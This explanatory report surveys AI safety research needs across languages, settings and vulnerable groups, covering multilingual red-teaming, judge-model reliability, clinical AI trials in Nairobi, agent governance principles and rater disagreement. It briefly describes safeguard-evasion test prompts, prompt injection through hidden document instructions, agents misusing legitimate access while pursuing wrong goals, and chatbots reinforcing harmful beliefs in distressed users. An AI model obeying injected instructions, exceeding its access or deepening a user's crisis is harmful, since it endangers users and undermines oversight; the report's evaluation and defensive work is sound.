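The next edition of the challenge focused on leaks of private data instead of stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages.

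### How far machine and human judges disagree

Most of these tests use one AI model to judge another's answers, since few teams can afford to have people read tens of thousands of them. The international network of AI safety institutes has checked how well this works. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test, first reported in June 2025, by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

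The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around safeguards. A third model judged the answers first, then people at the institutes judged them too, and the human verdicts took precedence. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, though the network didn't say which model was which. Every language was within about 10 to 15% of English.

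English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, the acceptability rate for English was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. On attempts to get around safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The human and machine judges disagreed on these shares of answers:

| Language | Disagreement |
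|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Japanese has far more digital text than Kiswahili, so the amount of data doesn't explain this order. The types of prompt explain some of it. Outside English, attempts to get around safeguards caused the most disagreement wherever the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese set didn't include any. In English, privacy prompts caused the most. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The machine judge often accepted such answers.

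This kind of error can hide a real gap between languages or create a false one. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Japanese, and that the machine judge catches all the unsafe answers in English but only half in Japanese. The judge would report 10% for English and 5% for Japanese, so the model would look twice as safe in Japanese. Newer judges may make fewer mistakes, but the average drop of 0.03 that *AIR-BENCH Live* found among the 12 models without perfect scores is too small to trust until people have checked a sample in each language.

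Human judges need to know which place's laws and culture to apply, as well as the language. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test misuse were no longer valid tests under Canadian law. Two fluent Cantonese speakers could therefore disagree about an answer because they live in different jurisdictions.

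The network has since extended the method to AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two agents in nine languages on 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks. This time two models judged the agents before people did. The human annotators could see the models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree and so made the models look more reliable as judges.

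### Who needs to do the research?

The MultiJail results favour having developers do safety work across languages centrally. If the gaps between languages close as models improve, testing for them is needed only temporarily, and only the developer of a closed model can retrain it. Translation is also cheap by these companies' standards. Mustafa and Wu cite a project that paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. If we assume each professional adapts ten prompts an hour, adapting 700 prompts into one language would cost at most $3,780.

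Developers and researchers may still neglect languages that bring in little money or prestige. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from major language-processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and set aside 28% as off-topic. The lead of English-only papers grew from 5 to 83 over that period. This lead is a number of papers rather than a percentage, so it would have grown about as much if the whole field had expanded seventeenfold with the same mix of languages. The count shows that English dominates, but it doesn't prove that other languages' share is shrinking.

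Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety tests designed to go beyond English. Only seven focused on low-resource languages, and 18 made no real allowance for dialects or for people who mix languages in the same sentence. Their scoring of the tests involved some judgement, since two reviewers gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time.

The case for local research is strongest where the test requires local knowledge. This work takes more effort than translation. A collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, for example, involved more than 20 institutions. But it doesn't always require the largest computers. Azime and colleagues trained small filters on their African data that competed with models up to 30 times larger. A research group in Addis Ababa or Lagos could build something similar without access to a frontier lab, and developers elsewhere could use the data to improve their own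 models.

A funder can find out which kind of work a language needs by testing the same model on two sets of prompts, one translated from English and one written locally, and having native speakers judge a sample of each. If the model does badly only on the translated set, the translation may be the problem. If it does badly on both, the developer should probably start with better safety training in that language. If it does badly only on the local set, the funder should pay people who can explain what it missed. The funder would need to repeat the comparison with each major new model, because a gap found in Llama 3 may not exist in the model a hospital installs next year.

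## How does the place of use change what needs study?

Two hospitals can install the same model in the same language and still need different safety research, because a wrong answer does more damage where nobody checks it. In Nairobi, an AI tool seemed to prevent more mistakes once managers had coached clinic staff to act on its warnings. But some dangers depend much less on the setting. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a problem wherever it runs, because the victims could be far away.

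### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on how people use it. For example, an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link is harmless if the link leads to a project plan, but it is phishing if the link leads to a page that steals passwords. Because the model writing the email has no access to the page, a developer could prevent every phishing email only by making the model refuse to write emails.

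"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that most defences against misuse should be in the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites. It also recommends that outsiders lead red-teaming, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a danger that it can't fix.

Their essay is mainly about misuse. They set aside overreliance on flawed medical advice, and say that studying the model makes sense there. The case for studying the setting as well comes from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, who propose three layers of evaluation and illustrate them with misinformation:

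- Capability: how often does the model make false statements?
- Human interaction: do people believe them? This depends on who is using the model and on whether the app labels its output clearly.
- Systemic impact: do the false statements damage public trust in shared sources of news? This depends partly on whether a country has institutions that people rely on to check facts.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to examine each component separately and add up the results to judge the whole system, which works badly when people and software can interact in many ways. Weidinger and colleagues consider capability tests essential but insufficient. Most of the language tests in the previous section are capability tests, since they show what a model says in Korean but not what a Korean patient then does. Researchers can share a capability result with everyone who uses the model,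 but they may have to repeat the other two kinds of study in each new setting.

### Dangers that follow the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so blanket claims either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor already grant part of this, accepting that sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them and that developers should therefore train models to refuse requests for them.

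Attackers can choose where to use a model, which is a further reason to study the model itself. A hospital's safeguards protect its own patients, but they don't stop someone elsewhere from asking the same model about pathogens. A funder concerned with ordinary errors should consider harm across all the places where people use a model, but someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one badly protected place. Tests of whether a model can give that help are therefore useful to every country.

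Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the information is already online, that the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work, and that most questions about that work are ordinary biology. This answer was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, since models have beaten PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical tests. They also reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the increase doesn't settle the argument, but it is a good reason to keep measuring what models can do.

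### One assistant in a hospital and a clinic

In a hypothetical example, a diagnostic assistant makes a serious error for 5% of patients, and 20% of uncaught errors cause serious harm. Specialists in a hospital catch 90% of the errors, while nobody in a clinic catches any.

Patients harmed per 1,000 = 1,000 × error rate × share of errors not caught × share of those that cause harm

Hospital: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

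Clinic: 1,000 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 10

Now suppose that the hospital's specialists come to trust the assistant and catch only 70% of its errors. The number of patients harmed there rises to 3, although the model hasn't changed. A funder can pay for one of three projects:

| Project | Harmed per 1,000 in the hospital | Harmed per 1,000 in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 |
| A model that makes half as many errors | 1.5 | 5 |
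| Ways to keep specialists alert, so that they catch 90% again | 1 | 10 |
| A system that refers doubtful cases to a doctor by phone | 2.7 | 4 |

(The doctor on the phone catches 60% of the clinic's errors, but only 10% of the errors that the hospital's specialists miss.)

The hospital gains most from research on keeping specialists alert, which does nothing for the clinic, while the phone referrals help the clinic most and hardly help the hospital. If both see the same number of patients, the better model prevents the most harm in total, even though it is neither place's first choice. If the clinic sees twice as many patients, the phone referrals prevent the most. The Delphi panel's single vulnerability rating for health care can't show these differences.

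### What happens without the assistant?

Allowing the assistant in the hospital but banning it in the clinic could be the wrong decision, although a regulator who saw only the first calculation might make it. Suppose the clinic has no doctor, and a health worker working alone makes a serious error for 150 of every 1,000 patients. If 20% of those errors cause harm, 30 patients are harmed without the assistant and 10 with it. If one in five of the harmed patients dies, refusing to deploy the assistant leads to four more deaths per 1,000 patients.

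Suppose also that the hospital's specialists would harm 2 patients per 1,000 without the assistant. With it, they harm 1 if they stay alert and 3 if they don't. The assistant can therefore be worth using in the clinic, where it harms more people, but not in the hospital.

Doctors are scarce in many places. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, put the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries. But even without AI, patients usually get some care. In Kenya, they often see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma. Other tools may also help. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced simple rule-based reminders in 2019–2020, along with other improvements, and adherence to national guidelines rose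 from 40% to over 90% within a year. Researchers should compare an AI tool with both a clinic's current practice and the best alternative the clinic could afford.

### Two studies in Nairobi's clinics

Penda has since tested a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinical officer's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it. Here the AI checks the human, which reverses the arrangement in the invented hospital.

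Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had access, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These reductions are worth having, but the error rates are uncertain because two doctors who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The doctors also saw only the written records, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes because of the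 tool could have looked more competent without treating the patient any better.

Patients' own reports provide little evidence of a benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of these data were missing. OpenAI also funded the study, helped analyse it and employs several of its authors.

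In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly in the background. Penda then made the tool faster, adjusted its warnings, coached staff and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The margins of error overlap, so some of this improvement may be chance, but Penda did not switch to a better model.

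A later trial measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They again gave AI Consult to about half the officers, chosen at random. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from one of the research centres involved, leads with the clinicians' better decisions. But the groups didn't differ significantly on the trial's main measure, which was whether treatment failed within 14 days.

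Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

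Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult. A child sent home with an undiagnosed heart defect might seem well for two weeks. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests future trials should follow patients for longer.

The trial also suggests what to improve. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red warnings and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it justified in 28%. For these clinics, research on why staff ignore good advice could therefore help more than a model that gives slightly better advice.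 But this sample contains only problems that the tool flagged, and a better model might also find serious errors that GPT-4o missed.

Neither study shows what would happen outside Penda. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards of care, where there is more room for improvement. It could also do less good, because Penda has electronic records, regular audits and managers who can see which warnings staff ignore, and a rural public clinic may have none of these. The model costs only about $0.04 per patient, so whether such a clinic can use the tool safely may depend on the cost of these supports.

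### Agents inside company systems

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot built on the same model, because it can act. A chatbot that misreads an invoice gives a wrong answer, while an agent with access to the company's bank account may pay the wrong person. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing such risks:

| Principle | What it requires |
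|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give the agent only the access that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| Auditability | Keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct its actions |
| Validated deployment | Before release, test the agent to a standard that suits its autonomy and task |
| Adversarial resilience | Withstand attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document |
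| Multi-agent stability | Stop failures from spreading between agents |
| Runtime assurance | Check that the agent still behaves as it did when it was approved |
| Interruptibility | Let people stop the agent and undo what it has done |
| Legibility | Make its decisions understandable |
| Human oversight | Involve people in risky or irreversible decisions |

The most mature principles come from ordinary computer security. Companies have long limited what each employee's account can do, so they already have tools for limiting an agent's access. According to the companion report, work on groups of agents, and on the outside tools and services that agents rely on, is much less developed.

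Groups of agents are hard to test because a group can fail even when each agent works as intended. Suppose a forecasting agent predicts a shortage of printer paper, and a purchasing agent responds by ordering more. If the forecasting agent then treats the order as evidence of rising demand, the two could keep ordering paper that nobody needs. Testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. If different companies own the agents, commercial secrecy may also prevent a joint test.

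As in the invented hospital, human oversight weakens when people must approve every step, because they get used to clicking "yes" and stop reading. The companion report cites Anthropic research in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. These users may have been supervising differently rather than less, but researchers need to check whether they interrupted at the right moments.

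Research needs also vary between companies. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run with all its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes it over may control the whole computer. A bank can employ security staff to isolate the agent, and might gain more from research on how its agents interact with those of other banks. A shopkeeper would probably gain more from an agent that is safe by default, because nobody in the shop will change the settings.

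The companion report finds similar principles in guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, which suggests that a bank in Shanghai and one in New York could use much of the same research. But its method of looking for principles that several sources recommend is better at finding agreement than disagreement. The report also leaves out agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent might misuse its legitimate access, so companies need research on the model itself as well as access controls.

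### Open-weight models on local computers

When people use a closed model through a company's servers, the company can monitor their requests and suspend their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a possible safety advantage of closed models. Misuse is easier to recognise from hundreds of requests, or after an attack has happened, than from a single request as it arrives. A developer can't monitor requests or suspend accounts when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

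Where a model runs matters most for deliberate misuse. A criminal who runs a model on his own laptop won't install a monitoring system, so the remaining defences are safeguards that survive retraining and defences outside the model, such as email scanners. Developers can also retrain a model for harm to see how dangerous it could become, but they need to do this before publishing it because they can't recall the copies afterwards.

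Honest users can do their own monitoring. Penda's own managers tracked AI Consult's warnings and found which ones staff were ignoring. The tool's design lets Penda replace GPT-4o with another model, so the network could in principle install an open-weight one and keep the same warnings and checks. It would then have to retest the tool, since a different model will make different mistakes.

Running a model locally could suit a clinic with an unreliable internet connection, but it makes faults harder to correct. Suppose that 1,000 clinics use a model that gives a wrong dose for a children's medicine. The developer of a closed model can correct the error for all of them at once. If the clinics have their own copies and 70% install the update within a month, 300 still have the faulty version. Clinics that run their own copies need a reliable way to hear about faults and install updates over a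 poor connection. Research on how to provide that would do little for a hospital that uses a closed model through the developer's servers.

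## Do the people most exposed to harm need different research?

The same answer from a model can harm one person and not another. An average test score is a poor guide to the risks for children, people in mental distress, and women and girls whom others put into sexual deepfakes. These groups need research that a general capability test doesn't provide, such as following users for months or studying people who have never used the model. Countries could probably share much of this work, because where people live explains only a little of how they judge a harmful answer. It is less clear what affected people themselves want studied, since surveys of them mostly cover other topics.

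### What an average score hides

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a chatbot's users are in stable circumstances, 15% have one serious problem, such as debt, and 5% have several at once. On a seven-point safety scale, the chatbot's advice scores 5.5 for the stable users, 4.5 for those with one problem and 3 for those with several. The average is 5.2. An update then raises the score for stable users to 5.7 and lowers it to 2 for those with several problems. The average rises to 5.3, so a developer who looks only at the average would call the update an improvement.

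A chatbot usually cannot reliably detect that a twelve-year-old typed a question. A diet plan that is harmless to an adult might be dangerous to a child, who is also less likely to notice if something in it is wrong. Research on what people consider harmful often leaves out children, too. For example, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) collected judgements from 1,500 people, all over 18. Adults then have to guess what would hurt a child. Researchers could instead follow children through a school term and record what they come to believe and do. They could also measure how often a model recognises a child from their writing, and how often it mistakes an adult for a child.

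For people in mental distress, the danger can build up over a long conversation. In *AI explained*, a UN News article on the scientific panel's 2026 report, Dickinson describes AI systems that reinforce harmful beliefs or behaviour, leading to crises, including suicide. Each reply might look kind and reasonable by itself, so a test that scores one answer at a time could miss a conversation that gradually convinces a frightened man that his family is plotting against him. Researchers need to study whole conversations, including what a model has stored from earlier days, and to work with clinicians who can recognise when someone is getting worse.

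The woman in a sexual deepfake may never have used AI. A capability test can show that a model makes realistic pictures of people, but not whether the person in a picture agreed to it. A human rater can't tell either, because a deepfake and a photograph taken with consent may look much the same. Much of the missing research is about what happens after someone makes the image: how quickly platforms remove copies, whether schools and police act on complaints, and what help targets find useful. For sexual images of children, the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes the technical science as comparatively mature, which is another reason to study enforcement.

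Funders would also need to know how common these harms are. Dickinson writes that women and children are most at risk from AI-generated sexual abuse material and explicit deepfakes, but gives no rates for these or for mental health crises. Ordinary samples of AI use are a bad way to find out. If one request in 10,000 were for a sexual deepfake, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have a 90% chance of containing none. A rate per user would also mislead, because one boy with an image generator can target every girl in his class. For deepfakes, researchers should ask possible targets what has happened to them, though this will miss people who don't know the images exist.

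### One answer, several users

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the safety score of a model's advice depends on who acts on it. The team used Reddit posts to write questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. American professionals with experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and the team kept three clients at each level for each of eight themes. A high-vulnerability client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

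Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It did this once without any information about the user and once with a client's profile. These are the approximate results:

| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4 | 5 |
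| High vulnerability | 3 | 3 |

The judge's rating of the same advice fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" when the judge knew the user was highly vulnerable. This held for all three models and both subjects.

Users often tell a model something about themselves, and it can adapt its answer. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They chose the facts using either professionals' ranking of what mattered for safety or regular users' ranking of what they would be likely to mention. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the user. The choice of ranking made no significant difference because the two rankings were nearly the same. On health, their top five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common.

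This overlap suggests that teaching people what to tell a chatbot would help little, since they say they would mention most of the right things anyway. Either five facts are too few, or the models make poor use of them. Developers can work on both problems, for example by training a model to ask a question before it gives advice.

The exact scores deserve less confidence. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's verdicts against those of human experts, and a judge given a long list of someone's troubles might mark down any answer. Researchers could test this by having a financial adviser write the best possible reply to a particular client. If o3 still gave it a 3, it would be scoring the client's situation rather than the advice. The scores also don't show what the client would have done without the chatbot, and flawed advice may be better than the alternative, as with the clinic that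 had no doctor.

Researchers in other countries could adapt this kind of test fairly cheaply, because Kempermann and colleagues published their questions and code. A team in Nairobi would mainly need Kenyan professionals to write new client profiles. They might describe a client who owes money to a mobile lending app and whose income also supports six relatives, rather than an American with credit card debt.

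Real conversations would be better evidence than conversations with invented clients, but the companies hold them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and it gives approved researchers access to data. Kempermann and colleagues argue that ChatGPT, which had 41.3 million EU users in March 2025, could come under these rules. If it does, European researchers could study distress in records that researchers in Ghana might never see, even if both groups thought the problem equally urgent.

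### Who judges what is harmful?

Most safety datasets rely on three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). For one part of its own dataset, 104 people in the United States, from a mix of age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For a second set of 990 conversations, raters in the United States and India rated each conversation 60 to 70 times in total.

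The majority of the 104 raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. Some of this disagreement may reflect the experts' knowledge of company policy, which covers matters such as promoting brands. But a majority vote can also hide well-founded objections from a minority. If only 20 of the 104 raters recognise an insult, because people use it against them, the majority will still call the conversation safe.

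Small panels can make two countries appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 40% of people in both India and the United States would call a certain answer unsafe. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of three would call it safe 65% of the time and unsafe 35% of the time. If a laboratory in Delhi and one in Chicago each asked one such panel, they would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time (2 × 0.648 × 0.352).

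Differences between groups often depend on more than one characteristic. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that ethnicity affected safety ratings only in combination with another factor, such as sex or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A developer who grouped them all as "Asian" might find no difference from White raters.

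Sex and ethnicity also affect how people judge harm in images. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters generally saw less harm to themselves than to others. The gap was smaller among women than among men, and smaller among non-White raters than among White ones. Greater sensitivity among women and non-White raters to the kinds of harm in the images would explain this. Asking raters only whether an image is "harmful" would mix judgements of harm to themselves with judgements of harm to others.

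Outsiders don't reliably judge harm the same way as the people a message targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that for content about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish communities, outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group saw none. For content about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Telling outside raters to be more cautious would therefore reduce the harm they miss, but also lead them to flag more content that members consider harmless.

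Some apparent differences between groups disappear when examined closely. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained models on the DICES ratings to infer the safety rules that each demographic group seemed to follow. For some groups, the distinctive rules often led to the same verdicts that everyone else reached.

Together, these characteristics explain little of the variation in how people rate harm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, and many of the requests were deliberately borderline. Raters' traits, including their sex, education, politics and psychological profile, explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. Features of the requests explained 27%. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to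 give lower ratings, and people who had experienced abuse online tended to give higher ones.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest one way tests could fail people in distress. Raters gave higher scores to requests that involved self-harm or harm to children. But when the analysis controlled for other features, the risk of psychological harm was associated with lower scores. A filter trained on average ratings might therefore catch an explicit request for self-harm methods but miss one that would gradually worsen someone's condition.

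### How much does country explain?

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed ratings from many countries. Of 1,062 candidate datasets, only eight recorded both where raters came from and their demographic traits. The study then assigned raters to cultural zones, groups of countries with similar answers in the long-running World Values Survey.

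Their basic statistical model treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

Rating = overall average + this rater's strictness + this item's severity + unexplained remainder

They measured how much the unexplained variation in strictness shrank when the model also knew a rater's demographic traits or cultural zone.

| Dataset and subject | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
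| DIVE: AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames: stereotypes in images | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM: chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990: chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality: hate speech | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
| D3: offensive text | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate: toxic text | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity: harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

(An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant. Demographics means age, sex and, where the dataset recorded it, ethnicity.)

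Cultural zone explained more than demographics in four datasets and less in the other four. The averages are almost equal, at 5.1% for cultural zone and 5.2% for demographics. But one dataset, CulturalFrames, raises the cultural average a lot. Its raters judged a different set of images in each country, so some of the apparent difference between countries may come from the images. Without CulturalFrames, the averages are 3.2% for cultural zone and 5.4% for demographics. Similarly, gender made more difference than region in the United Nations' 2024 survey of experts.

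On either measure, about 95% of the variation in strictness is between people of the same background. Two women of the same age from the same country can easily differ more than the average Indian and the average American do. Saakyan and colleagues analysed age, sex and ethnicity together, so their figures don't show how much age contributes by itself.

A small average effect can still change whether particular items are judged unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards "survival" (roughly, security) or self-expression. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were ones that only one of the four groups would probably call unsafe. One was a comment criticising the Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from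 secular, self-expressive countries did.

The 10% figure is sensitive to small samples because the method accepts groups with as few as three raters. If two of the three call an item unsafe and all eight raters in another group call it safe, the estimated probability that only the smaller group objects is 69%, above the required 50%. But if 30% of people in every group objected to the item, at least two of three raters would object about 22% of the time by chance. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the required probability to 70%, the share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3%.

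An item that only one group considers unsafe has been described as a "false negative" when the other groups' raters let it through. That label is reasonable for a threat or a slur, but more doubtful for criticism of a church. If an AI company blocked everything that any group of countries disliked, people could lose the chance to complain about powerful institutions. Offence and injury need separate research, because a woman in a sexual deepfake is harmed even if every rater finds the image funny.

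Language models can't yet replace raters from different cultures. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict each group's judgments. On the only dataset in the test that included all four groups, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that labeled everything unsafe. Trained models were more useful for finding items that cultures might disagree on. A team with a small budget could use such a model to choose which items to show to people in several countries.

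PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset, has the widest geographic range of these studies, with participants born in 75 countries. They talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, including some controversial where they lived, and rated the replies. Because each person rated their own conversations, PRISM can't show whether a Brazilian and a Briton would disagree about the same reply. All the participants spoke English, and most were White, Western and educated.

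Before these conversations, the participants rated the importance of several qualities in an AI model from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Some people want a chatbot that shares their outlook and others don't care, so researchers would misrepresent many members of a community if they set their agenda as though the whole community wanted one.

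### What do affected people put first?

Public surveys seem the obvious place to look for affected people's priorities. The UN Development Programme surveyed people in 21 countries, including China, India and Brazil, that are home to nearly two-thirds of the world's population. According to The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds*, about 70% of people in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to raise productivity within a year. Two in three respondents expected to use it in education, health or work.

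These answers are about hopes, so they can't show which dangers people want researchers to study. A farmer may expect AI to increase her income and still fear that someone will use it to clone her voice. If anything, high hopes are a reason to expect people to use AI more and so be more exposed to harm, including people who can get little help when something goes wrong.

These results come from different questions than those asked in the study of trust in AI that Abungu and colleagues cite and in the UK institute's survey on whether AI should express emotions. That difference alone could explain any apparent contrast between optimism in poorer countries and caution in Britain. To compare priorities across countries, researchers have to ask the same question in each country and make respondents choose among priorities.

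Even an identical question may not mean the same thing everywhere. "Do you trust AI?" could make one person think of a chatbot and another of police cameras. Someone with no experience of AI may also say they trust it because nothing has gone wrong yet. None of these three surveys, as reported, shows whether country explains people's research priorities better than age, education or trust in AI.

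News coverage gives another rough idea of public concerns. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 articles that described negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. Societal risks, such as lost jobs, deception and election interference, came first in every region:

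| Region | Articles that mention societal risks | Main source of the region's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 55.6% | Nigeria (55%) |
| Europe | 52.2% | United Kingdom (68%) |
| North America | 50.9% | United States (91%) |
| Oceania | 50.2% | Australia (65%) |
| Asia | 48.6% | India (48%) |
| Middle East | 43.0% | Israel (92%) |

(The last column gives each country's share of all the articles collected in the region, including those that described no harm.)

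The African and Asian figures don't clearly show that these regions care more about society than about the existential risks that worry the West. Asia's share of articles about societal risks is lower than Europe's or North America's, and legal and rights-related risks came second in every region. Africa did have the smallest share of articles about existential risks, while Europe and the Middle East had the largest, at about 9%.

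Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared news values and the influence of technology companies may make coverage more alike. Their choice of English-language outlets probably also makes the coverage in their sample more alike. An English-language newspaper in Tokyo may choose different stories from a newspaper that most Japanese people read. The sample also had no articles from Latin America and only 549 from China.

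An outlet's politics sometimes made more difference than its region. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 34.3% of European articles, but in 52.1% of those from left-wing European outlets. That 18-point gap is about twice the gap between Oceania (38.3%) and Asia (29.5%). Left-wing outlets supplied only 2.5% of the European articles, so the exact figure is uncertain, but adding or removing a few newspapers could clearly change which risks a region's coverage seems to emphasize.

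The categories and labels have weaknesses too. "Societal risks" is so broad that it had a good chance of coming first. When Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human coders, about 31% of the effects it labelled societal belonged in other categories. Their instructions to the model also define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the text from another category. The model still found 95% of the existential risks the coders identified, so it seems to have relied on the category's name.

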